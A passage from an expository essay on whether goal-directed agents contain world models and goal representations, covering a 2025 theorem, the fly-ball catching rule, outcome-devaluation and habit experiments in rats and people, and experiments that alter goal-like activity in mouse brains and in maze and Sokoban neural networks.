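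The experiment also doesn't test whether agents built without a world model acquire one anyway. Its agents already had an explicit model, which they learned from their training steps and used to plan. The experiment does show that the recovery procedure can recover an existing model from the agents' choices alone.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their maximum failure rate is below 50%. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the low count and the high count every time would reveal nothing through its choices, yet would still succeed at least half as often as the best policy.

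He also extends the theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in, and it holds even if every state looks the same. This is possible because the test goals have no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random, and it will eventually reach the middle square and try the step often enough. The agent needs to know how likely the step is to succeed to choose its first move, but the later moves require no knowledge.

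Such an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out, because the goals refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to the agent's observations, an agent in a world that always looked the same could be perfect without knowing anything about that world. He also suspects that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry. The extension therefore depends heavily on how the goals are stated.

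Cifuentes also simplifies the questions by having the agent choose between outcomes such as one success and five failures in a row, rather than counting successes. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than the general bound in the original theorem.

### Containing a model and consulting it

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model that simulates environments, cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That summary is fair only if "world model" means information that someone could extract from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

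An artillery table illustrates the difference. It lists how high to point the gun for each distance, and a physicist could work out the strength of gravity from it. But when a gunner looks up 3,000 metres and reads off an angle, neither the gunner nor the table uses that value.

We can build such a table for the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 20 attempts for each combination, the table needs about 40,000 first moves for the counting questions, plus 400 entries that give the next action on the way from any state to any other. A programmer who knew the probabilities could write this table and then delete the probabilities. The table would pass the test, and researchers could recover all the probabilities from it, although using the table never involves looking one up.

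A defender could reply that this works only because the test uses so few goals. The number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that a table for all of them would be impossibly large, and an agent of realistic size would have to compute its choices from something more compact. That is plausible, and a world model that the agent consults is the obvious candidate. But the theorem doesn't include this additional argument about size and efficiency. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the term "world model" is still loosely defined and that people can even regard a policy as implicitly containing one.

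We can test whether an agent uses a stored probability by changing it and seeing what else changes. If we change the probability for the icy step to 25% in the robot's model, a robot that plans with the model should revise every choice that depends on that step. Changing one entry in the table alters only one choice. Researchers have made this kind of change inside neural networks by altering the networks' stored plans.

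The theorem is also about accurate models, because it measures success in the actual world. An agent with a false model may fail too often for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent does well according to its own model, whether or not that model is true, and the procedure then recovers that model. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

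### Catching a ball without predicting where it lands

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep looking at it instead of storing a description. In baseball, for example, an outfielder has a few seconds to reach a ball that may land dozens of metres away, and he seems to need to predict where it will come down.

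The physicist Seville Chapman showed in 1968 that he needn't. Suppose a ball is coming straight towards the fielder, and ignore air resistance. At each moment, divide the ball's height by its horizontal distance from him. This ratio is the tangent of the angle at which he looks up. If he is standing where the ball will land, the ratio rises at a constant rate. For a ball that leaves the bat at 20 metres per second forwards and 20 upwards, and lands 80 metres away after four seconds, the ratios are roughly:

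| Time since the hit | Fielder at 70 m | Fielder at 80 m | Fielder at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 seconds | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

At 70 metres the ratio rises faster and faster, and at 90 metres it rises more and more slowly. So the fielder can follow a simple rule, which is to run backwards if the rise is speeding up and forwards if it is slowing down. If he keeps the rate constant, he will reach the right place when the ball does, without having to work out where that place is.

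Chapman's case was only geometric, and it didn't cover balls hit to one side. In *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls* (1995), Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed that fielders catch these balls by running so that the ball appears to follow a straight line against the background. The fielders they filmed ran along curved paths that kept the ball's apparent path nearly straight. A fielder who had predicted the landing place would probably run directly to it.

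Curved paths suggest that fielders don't predict where the ball will land, but a fielder who kept correcting a poor prediction might also run along a curve. In a better test, published in 2009, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had people catch balls in virtual reality and changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The catchers' movements fitted Chapman's rule, but not McBeath's straight-line rule or the idea that catchers predict the landing place.

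People may still use prediction to catch a ball. In *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies* (2016), Boris Belousov and colleagues simulated a catcher that planned with a model of the ball and of its own uncertainty. When it had enough time to watch the ball, its movements matched the known rules of thumb. When it had little time relative to its reaction time, it moved predictively instead. Behavior that seems to follow a rule of thumb can therefore come from planning with a model, just as behavior that seems planned can come from a lookup table.

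The fielder seems to have a goal representation, since he knows that he is trying to catch the ball, but he doesn't need to predict where it will land. A machine that followed Chapman's rule would need even less. It would store only the instruction to keep the rate constant, which refers to neither the catch nor the landing place.

### Weak and strong anticipation

Daniel Dubois, who works on the mathematics of anticipatory systems, calls anticipation *weak* if it relies on a model's predictions, as in Rosen's definition, and *strong* if the system's own dynamics produce it without a separate model. In *On Strong Anticipation* (2010), Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey applied this distinction to living things. They argued that an organism can anticipate because of how it is coupled to its environment, and that psychologists have been too quick to assume internal models.

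One of their main examples comes from physics, where Henning Voss showed in 2000 that one system can run ahead of another that drives it. The follower obeys the same equations as the leader, plus a correcting push that depends on the gap between where the leader is now and where the follower was, say, half a second ago. The push vanishes only if those two positions match. Once the follower settles into this pattern, it stays half a second ahead of the leader, even though it receives only present and past information.

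Stepp and Turvey can fairly say that no part of the follower computes a forecast and then acts on it. But the follower stays ahead because it obeys the leader's equations, so the whole follower could be called a working model of the leader, a description Conant and Ashby would have accepted. Chapman's rule is a clearer counterexample to the claim that pursuing a goal requires a model, because a running fielder moves nothing like a ball in flight.

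### When conditions change

Coupling works well when the world changes in a way the agent can see. If a gust of wind slows the ball, it immediately appears to rise at a different rate, and the fielder adjusts. A fielder who had computed the landing place at the start and stopped watching would run to the wrong spot.

But a model helps when the fielder loses sight of the ball. If the ball passes in front of the sun, Chapman's rule gives no guidance until it reappears, while a fielder with even a rough model can keep running towards where the ball should be. Voss's follower also depends on a continuing signal. If the leader's motion is chaotic and the signal stops, small differences between the two grow until the follower no longer anticipates the leader.

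The rule also works only while running backwards slows the apparent rise of the ball. If an experimenter reversed this relation in a virtual-reality headset, the rule would make every error worse, and the fielder would need some way of learning the new relation. Trees near street lamps have a similar problem because artificial light has broken the link between day length and season, and they have no other rule to switch to.

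New goals are harder still for such systems. Chapman's rule gets the fielder to the ball, but it doesn't let him tell a teammate where the ball will land. The 2025 theorem applies to agents that can handle many such goals, but only while the environment's rules stay the same. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged world. An agent can plan well for any goal if it knows that two things always change together. But if someone then alters one of them from outside, the agent also needs to know which causes the other.

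## Experiments in which the expected outcome is changed or withheld

A monkey that sees someone hide a banana under a cup and later goes to that cup may expect a banana, may expect food of any kind, or may just have learned that going to cups brings a reward. The American psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh found a way to tell these apart in *An Experimental Study of Representative Factors in Monkeys* (1928). He let a monkey watch him put a piece of banana under one of two cups. Behind a screen, he secretly replaced the banana with lettuce, then removed the screen and let the monkey choose.

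Tinklepaugh's monkeys readily ate lettuce if they had seen him hide lettuce. But after a swap, a monkey would run to the correct cup, lift it, reach out and stop before touching the lettuce. It looked around the cup and searched nearby, and sometimes it shrieked at the people watching. Unless it was very hungry, it left the lettuce uneaten.

A monkey that expected only food would have had no reason to keep searching after finding the lettuce. So the monkey must have remembered something that distinguished the banana from lettuce. Perhaps it remembered only how good the hidden food was, and the lettuce was not as good. This would explain why it refused the lettuce, and might even explain why it kept searching.

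The monkey discovered the swap only after it had run to the cup, so the swap couldn't have affected its run. The experiment shows that the monkey expected a banana, but not that this expectation made it run. To show that, an experimenter has to change what the animal expects before it acts.

### Making the reward unattractive

In *outcome devaluation*, an experimenter trains an animal to work for a reward, makes the reward unattractive, and then tests whether the animal still works for it. The standard example is a study that the Cambridge psychologists Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the procedure:

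1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of pellet, either sugar or grain. They also received the other type free, whether or not they pressed.
2. The experimenters took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one type of pellet, until they refused to eat it. For the experimental group, this was the type they had earned by pressing. For the control group, it was the free type.
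3. The experimenters brought the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The experimental group pressed the lever less than the control group. Rats in both groups had been ill and had eaten both types of pellet, and the lever now did nothing for either group. The groups differed only in whether the pellet they now refused was the one they had worked for. If illness had simply made the rats sluggish or put them off food in general, both groups would have slowed down equally.

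Withholding the food at the test is essential. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat could have pressed it, tasted something disgusting and pressed less from then on, without ever having expected a particular pellet. Because no pellets came, the rats could not have learned during the test that the pellets had become unpleasant. They had learned this earlier, when the lever was absent. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned on different occasions, that pressing produced this pellet and that this pellet was now bad.

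None of the rats could earn a pellet by pressing during the test, so the food they received afterward can't explain the difference between the groups. The method also helps when an action could serve more than one goal. If making the sugar pellets disgusting reduces pressing and making the grain pellets disgusting doesn't, the rat was pressing for sugar.

The comparison with the control group doesn't rule out the possibility that the lever simply reminds the rats of the pellets, since they saw it shortly before eating the pellets they had earned. If the pellets are now disgusting, that reminder might keep a rat away from the lever even if it doesn't know that pressing produces anything. In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues ruled this out by giving rats a single pole, which they pushed left for one food and right for another. After one food was devalued, the rats pushed less in the direction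 that had produced it. The sight of the pole couldn't explain this, because the rats saw the same pole whichever way they pushed.

### Acting on an out-of-date value

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found in the early 1990s that becoming ill after consuming sugar often does not immediately change how much a rat values it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises the experiments. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in one session. The experimenters then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, either immediately or after a delay long enough that the nausea no longer put them off the sugar. At a later test without sugar, the rats injected immediately pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again in between.

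The rats pressed less only after tasting the sugar again, which suggests that the illness alone had not taught them that sugar is followed by nausea. Balleine and colleagues propose that devaluation takes two steps. The illness creates a hidden link between the sugar and nausea, but the rat learns that the sugar is now unpleasant only by tasting it again. They call this second step *incentive learning*. Similarly, a man who was once ill after eating prawns might happily book a table at a seafood restaurant and feel revolted only when the plate arrives.

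Hunger has the same delayed effect. In 1992, Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food and then tested them when they were hungry, again with the food withheld. Hunger had no detectable effect on how fast they pressed unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

An ordinary devaluation experiment lowers both the pellet's actual value to the rat and the value the rat has stored, so it is unclear which of the two drives the pressing. Here the rat is trained while full and tested while hungry, so food is now worth more to it, but its stored value is still the one from training. Its pressing follows the stored value. This is strong evidence that a present representation drives the pressing, even when that representation is wrong about the rat's own needs.

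A rat can also act on old and new values at once. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a session in which this earned sugar, they injected the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Eight rats were injected immediately and the other eight six hours later. Both groups had worked at similar rates in that session, between 5.5 and 6.9 responses a minute for each action. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often.

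In a second experiment, Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill immediately, then let half of them taste the sugar again and gave the rest water. Tasting the sugar reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second. The researchers conclude that actions close to the food depend on an immediate, Pavlovian reaction, in which cues associated with the food attract or repel the animal, while earlier actions depend on the value the rat learned the last time it tasted the food.

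The psychologist Robert Rescorla questioned whether incentive learning was necessary. In 1992 and 1994, he reported that a single illness reduced rats' responding for the food involved, even though they never tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues reply that their rats had to push open a panel after pressing the lever, whereas Rescorla's could reach the food directly, so pressing a lever or pulling a chain was the last step before the food. An experiment from 1995 supports this explanation. When the experimenters removed the panel, rats changed how much they pressed as soon as their hunger changed. The groups are small, but together the results make it hard to say that a single stored value for sugar guides everything a rat does to get it.

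### Rats that keep pressing for food they refuse

In 1982, Adams reported that extra training can remove the effect of devaluation. Moderately trained rats pressed less for a pellet that had made them ill, but rats trained for much longer pressed about as often as rats that still liked the pellet. Psychologists call such behaviour a *habit*, and usually explain it by saying that the lever and the box now trigger the press directly, so the rat no longer needs to represent what it will get.

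The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. Perez and Dickinson note that every attempt to show devaluation in lever-pressing rats before 1981 had failed. Those studies used *interval schedules*, in which a new reward becomes available only after a delay, as nectar does in a flower. Adams and Dickinson used a *ratio schedule*, in which every press has the same chance of producing a reward.

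Suppose that on a ratio schedule one press in ten earns a pellet, and that on an interval schedule a new pellet becomes available after 30 seconds on average. On the ratio schedule, the pellets earned per minute are *B*/10, where *B* is the number of presses per minute. A common formula for the interval schedule is *B*/(*tB* + *a*), where *t* is the average interval in minutes and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment. With *a* set to 1, the formulas give:

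| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio | Pellets per minute, interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.82 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 1.90 |

Pressing four times as fast gets a rat four times as much food on the ratio schedule, but only 14% more on the interval schedule. Dickinson has argued that rats use the correlation between how fast they press and how fast food arrives to learn that pressing produces food. There is hardly any such correlation on an interval schedule, even though every pellet depends on a press.

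In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared rats trained on ratio and interval schedules, matching the probability that a lever press would produce a pellet. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. The result was the same when the researchers instead matched how often pellets arrived.

This idea could also explain the effect of long training. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely experiences what happens when it presses more or less. The idea also fits a 2010 result from Kosaki and Dickinson, in which rats remained sensitive to devaluation when they chose between two levers that delivered different foods on interval schedules. While a rat was pressing one lever, it wasn't pressing the other or getting the other's food, so it experienced a correlation between pressing each lever and getting that lever's food.

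If this is right, a rat that presses for food it won't eat lacks an up-to-date belief that pressing produces the food, though it may still represent the food itself accurately.

### The goose and the wasp

Other animals seem to ignore even an obvious change. In 1938, Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of its nest. The goose reaches over the egg and pulls it back with the underside of its bill, moving the bill from side to side to stop the egg slipping away. If someone removes the egg after the pull has begun, the goose often continues to draw its bill all the way back to the nest.

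Lorenz and Tinbergen also noticed that when the egg has gone, the side-to-side movements stop but the pull continues. Some part of the goose's control of its movements has registered the loss, which counts against the explanation that the goose keeps pulling because it doesn't know the egg has gone. Once the pull has begun, it doesn't seem to depend on any expectation of getting the egg back, though this doesn't explain what made the goose start.

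A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag it inside. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while a wasp was in its burrow. The wasp brought the cricket back to the entrance and then went in to inspect again. Fabre did this forty times, and each time the wasp repeated the inspection. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have since used the wasp as a standard example of mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

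Fred Keijzer, in *The Sphex Story* (2013), points out that retellings of Fabre's experiment, in which he moved a wasp's cricket while she inspected her burrow, usually leave out the rest of his report. When Fabre repeated the experiment with wasps from another colony, they dragged the cricket straight in after two or three moves. Even the wasp that never stopped inspecting may have had good reason to, because whatever moved the cricket might also have entered the burrow.

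People can also make the opposite mistake and infer a plan where there is none. *Portia* spiders hunt by taking detours during which they lose sight of their prey, and they seem to survey the route before they set off. Okasha cites experiments suggesting that they choose each direction by a simple rule about horizontal lines in view. Inferring a plan or its absence from a single striking performance is risky, so the devaluation test compares groups.

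### Five attempts to create habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that long practice turns people's actions into habits, as it does with rats. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Participants who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

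de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to find such an effect, two of which closely copied the 2009 study.

| Experiment | People | What they worked for | Shortest training | Longest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | avoiding a shock | 2 trials per picture | 33 trials per picture |
| 1B | 72 | avoiding a loud noise | 4 trials per picture | 96 trials per picture |
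| 2 | 43 | coins worth points | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture |
| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | 16 blocks | 96 blocks |

In Experiment 1A, participants pressed a left or right pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist on that side. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that it was now safe. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and the amount of training made no significant difference. The participants only needed to be told about the change, whereas Balleine's rats had needed to experience it.

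Experiment 1B came closest to a positive result. Participants with 48 trials per picture differed from those with 4 in how selectively they responded (p = 0.028). But participants with 96 trials did not differ from those with 4, which is hard to explain if practice builds habits.

In Experiment 3A, participants who had trained for one day reduced their pressing for the food they had just filled up on by 0.24 presses a second. After three days of training, the reduction was 0.40, so if anything longer training made participants more responsive. However, de Wit and colleagues reminded participants every day that they needn't press for food they didn't want, whereas Tricomi's participants received instructions only on the first day. The reminders may have encouraged people to think about the food.

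### Habits, or a goal that hasn't changed?

Two other groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also repeated Tricomi's experiment without finding an effect of longer training. But in both studies, most participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after short training. Both groups suggested that the task creates habits within a day, so extra practice would have no further effect.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think these participants were still pursuing a goal. Someone who is full of crisps can reasonably keep earning more to eat tomorrow, since she doesn't have to eat them now. Others may keep pressing because they are bored, or because they think a high score will please the experimenter. In such cases, reducing the person's appetite has not changed her goal.

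A later experiment used money instead of a snack. Participants learned to press keys for two outcomes that both paid, and then one of the outcomes began to cost them money. Of the 107 people analysed, 55 had one day of training and 52 had three. Extra training again had no effect, but this time most participants adjusted to the change. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood which outcome had changed. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies, they found that people whose appetite for the snack had fallen least also looked most habitual.

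This analysis is correlational, and the switch from food to money changed more than how well the devaluation worked. Still, it exposes a weakness in how researchers interpret these tests. They can treat a participant's failure to adjust as a habit only if they know that the outcome became less attractive to that participant, and they can't learn this from the group's average rating.

People do form habits under some conditions. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game on participants' own phones and found that longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players, who trained more and won more, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Other researchers have found that people made habitual errors when forced to respond very quickly, but the same people made goal-directed choices when they had more time.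 These people seem to have had both a habit and a goal, and to have needed more time to act on the goal.

The laboratory experiments may also be too short. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) likewise finds no effect of repetition, and suggests that measurable habits might take weeks or months of practice. It adds that researchers haven't always replicated the effect of long training in rats either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative result from a different kind of test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it.

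### What form the stored outcome takes

A rat could pass Adams and Dickinson's test with only a very simple representation of the food. A vivid memory of a pellet's taste and texture would make it press the lever less, but so would a link from the lever to some internal marker for "that food" and another link from the marker to "bad".

In one set of experiments, thirsty rats learned to make different responses for drinks that differed only in a minor flavouring. When experimenters later paired one flavouring with illness, the rats less often made the response that had earned it. When they paired a flavouring with sugar instead, the rats made the response for that flavouring more often. So the rats had stored a detail of the drink that hardly mattered when they learned the response. But a remembered taste and a marker for each flavouring would explain these results equally well.

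The test also does not establish *when* the rat uses its knowledge of which pellet the lever produces. On the standard account, the rat considers pressing the lever, anticipates the pellet, and holds back because the pellet is now disgusting. But the rat might instead have remembered the lever earlier, while it was ill or tasting the pellet again, and become less inclined to press it at that point. It would then press less at the test without anticipating anything, and would have needed to know which pellet the lever produced only while its attitude to the lever was changing.

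In both cases, the rat's behaviour depends on stored information about the outcome, but a representation of the pellet guides the press as it happens only in the first. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to interfere with that representation after the revaluation, just as the rat was about to press, which requires access to its brain.

Okasha doubts that any list of behavioural criteria could fully settle whether an animal acts from something like a belief and a desire. Dickinson has proposed two criteria for a goal-directed action, which must be sensitive to whether the animal currently wants the outcome and to whether the action causes it. Okasha considers the second too strict, because an animal could act on a simple belief about where food is without being able to learn what its own actions cause. Tinklepaugh's monkey, looking for a missing banana, might be such an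 animal, since the swap tested what it expected to find under the cup, not what it knew about the effects of lifting the cup.

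## Changing the stored goal inside brains and neural networks

Devaluation experiments can't show whether a rat's representation of its food guides each press as it happens, because testing that would require altering the representation inside the rat's brain. Neuroscientists can now do something close to this in mice, and it is easier in artificial neural networks, where researchers can read and overwrite any number. In these experiments, researchers alter the internal activity that seems to represent a goal, a place or a plan, but leave the world unchanged. They then check whether behaviour follows the altered activity or the world.

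### Why recording is not enough

The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains *place cells*, neurons that fire mainly when an animal is in a particular place. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded these cells while rats found their way to a goal in a maze. The cells also fired more when the rat was moving towards particular points, which were clustered around the goal. When the experimenters moved the goal, these points moved towards its new location.

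So the hippocampus contains information about where the goal is, but the recordings don't show that the rat uses it to get there. Suppose a driver follows a satnav to an address, and a passenger copies the same address into a diary. You could predict where the car will go from either one, but only changing the address in the satnav would send the car somewhere else. Activity that tracks a goal could be like the diary, a copy of information that the animal uses elsewhere in its brain.

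Changing the activity can tell these cases apart, but it also needs a comparison. Disturbing almost any part of a brain might alter what an animal does, so experimenters also have to disturb something else by a similar amount and show that the behaviour does not change in the same way.

### Making mice lick in the wrong place

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, a mouse had to spend three seconds in a reward zone near the far end and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times outside the zone, the trial ended and it had to wait in front of a white screen. The mice got about 61% of trials right.

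The researchers had given the mice's neurons two extra proteins. One glows when a neuron is active, and the other makes a neuron fire when laser light hits it. In each session, they watched about 600 neurons for 15 minutes and identified the place cells and the parts of the track they responded to. Then, every time the mouse passed the 105-centimetre mark, they stimulated a chosen group of cells over about one second. The reward zone began 55 centimetres further on, at 160 centimetres.

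When the researchers activated place cells for the reward zone, the mice licked more at the stimulation point, where there was nothing to drink (p = 0.0098, from 12 sessions with 8 mice). On average, only about 15 of these cells responded to the laser. The mice failed more trials for licking outside the zone in these sessions than in sessions when the researchers stimulated place cells for the start of the track.

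Licking at that point did not increase when the researchers stimulated place cells for the start of the track, or when they used no stimulation. It also did not increase when they stimulated neurons that were not place cells, even though more neurons responded in those sessions. This makes it unlikely that the mice licked just because the laser had excited their brains. The laser probably also hit some neurons outside the layer the researchers were watching, but that was true for every group.

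The experiment may not have changed the mouse's *goal*. The mouse behaved as if it had already arrived at the reward zone, so the simplest explanation is that the stimulation changed its estimate of where it was, which is part of its world model. Its goal of getting sugar water could have stayed the same. Results from the other group of place cells support this explanation. When the researchers activated cells for the start of the track while the mice were halfway along it, the mice more often ran past the reward zone, as if they thought they had further to go.

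Some hippocampal neurons respond to the reward, wherever it is, and the researchers couldn't completely separate these from place cells. They estimate that they activated only one or two of these reward-responsive neurons at a time. Even if those neurons had caused all of the licking, the mouse would still have been responding to a change in its brain, because the track hadn't changed.

At first the mice slowed down during the stimulation, but in later trials they slowed down before it started, apparently because they had learned to anticipate it. After the stimulation trials ended, they licked less than before in the real reward zone, and many place cells had shifted their preferred locations, including cells that the laser had not targeted. The intervention therefore changed the wider map as well as inserting a false location.

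Robinson and colleagues activated cells but did not silence any, so they did not show that a mouse *needs* these cells to find the reward. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals without a working hippocampus can still take new routes to a goal that stays in the same place. At least some goals must therefore be available elsewhere in the brain.

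### Rats that move by activating a distant place

In the mouse experiment, the researchers imposed the activity. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, asked whether rats could produce such activity themselves when it was useful. The experiment had three stages:

1. A rat ran on a treadmill to a series of visible goals in a virtual arena while electrodes recorded its hippocampus.
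2. The researchers used these recordings to train a *decoder*, a program that worked out the rat's location in the arena from its brain activity.
3. They disconnected the treadmill. The rat now moved through the arena only by producing activity that the decoder read as a different location.

Three rats learned to reach the goals this way. They took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, although the decoding added a few seconds. They usually kept moving their legs, which no longer had any effect, but in 10 of 161 trials they reached the goal while staying still. To check that the rats weren't just wandering, the researchers shuffled the goals and found that the recorded paths would have taken much longer to reach them.

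In a second task, the rat stayed in the centre of the arena and moved an object to the goal by activating the representation of the place where the object should go. It earned reward for as long as the object touched the goal. In 34 of the 38 periods when a rat kept the treadmill almost still for at least eight seconds, it was guiding the object to the goal or holding it there. A fourth rat failed at both tasks.

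These results show that a rat can activate its representation of a place it isn't in, and keep that representation active for many seconds to get something. An agent needs some ability like this to represent a goal before reaching it, and Robinson's mice didn't demonstrate it.

But the rats moved because the researchers had connected the decoder to the arena. Outside the experiment, the hippocampus has no such connection to a rat's surroundings, so the result can't show that activity representing a distant place normally makes a rat walk there. The researchers also didn't alter this activity to see what the rats would do. The goal was visible, so the rats didn't have to remember its location.

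The last of these limits matters less in a later experiment, *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* (2025). Rats earned rewards for activating the representation of a location that the experimenters had chosen, without any specific cue to remind them of it. They learned to do this and adapted when the target location changed. Their activity typically jumped straight to the target region without tracing a route there. That looks more like thinking of a destination than planning a journey, though here too the reward depended on the activity, not on going anywhere.

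### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a neural network that another group had trained to guide a simulated mouse to cheese. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner of the maze. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of the mazes where it had to choose between the two.

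At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and processes it through a series of layers. Halfway through, its activity forms 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called *channels*. The researchers found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese.

They then changed a single number, out of 32,768, in one of these channels. When they set it to a high value at a position with no cheese, the simulated mouse often went there, even when this meant ignoring real cheese elsewhere in the maze. The position of the edit determined where the mouse went. This matters because a random disturbance might stop the mouse from going to the cheese, but would be unlikely to send it to the particular square the researchers had picked.

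In a larger test, they removed the cheese and used the edit to target each open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the network's probabilities of taking the right step at each point on the direct route to the target.

| Change | Average score in 13 × 13 mazes |
|---|---|
| One number in one channel | 0.647 |
| One number in each of the 11 channels | 0.695 |

These scores are not success rates. If the probability of a correct step were 0.647 at every step of a ten-step route, the network would complete the route without a wasted step only about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6% of the time. It could still arrive after some wasted steps. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the researchers did not find.

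The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. They still made the network more likely to reach those squares, but often not by enough to get it there. The network had a separate tendency to head for the corner, and changing the cheese channels didn't remove it.

In another test, the researchers replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from a different maze, rather than with artificial values. They then checked whether the network's preferred move changed where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been close to zero.

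### Did the network's goal change?

Since the cheese is in the picture, the channels might only register something in the network's current input. In that case, the edit changes the network's model of the maze, making the network respond as if there were cheese on an empty square. Its goal, if it has one, would still be to reach cheese.

Another experiment supports this interpretation. Mini and colleagues measured the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference between the two from the network's activity while it was running. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved just as it did when the cheese was hidden. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. If the difference represented how much the network "wanted" cheese, adding it should have had some effect.

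The researchers had better evidence of changing a goal when they targeted the top-right corner of the maze. They compared the network's activity in a maze with its activity in a copy where the open path reached further into that corner, then added the difference to the network's activity. This made the network more likely to head for the corner, even though there was no cheese there. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that adding the difference raised that priority. But subtracting the same difference did not make the network less likely to go there, so this explanation is incomplete.

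### Reading a plan out of a Sokoban player

A representation of a future movement is harder to explain as a response to something visible. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The board shows where the boxes and targets are, but not which way each box will go.

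Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in world model or planning procedure. To find out whether it had developed plans anyway, they used *linear probes*, simple programs that try to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto it, and from where. Both did far better than similar probes that were given only the board.

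Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the player wait five steps before its first move. This suggests that the network was working on a plan, but a probe can predict a move from information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers tried to change the plan.

The researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, in which the network normally took the short one. A probe learns a pattern of activity for each of its answers. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with patterns of similar size from random, untrained probes.

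| Layer edited | Player's route, real probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, real probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
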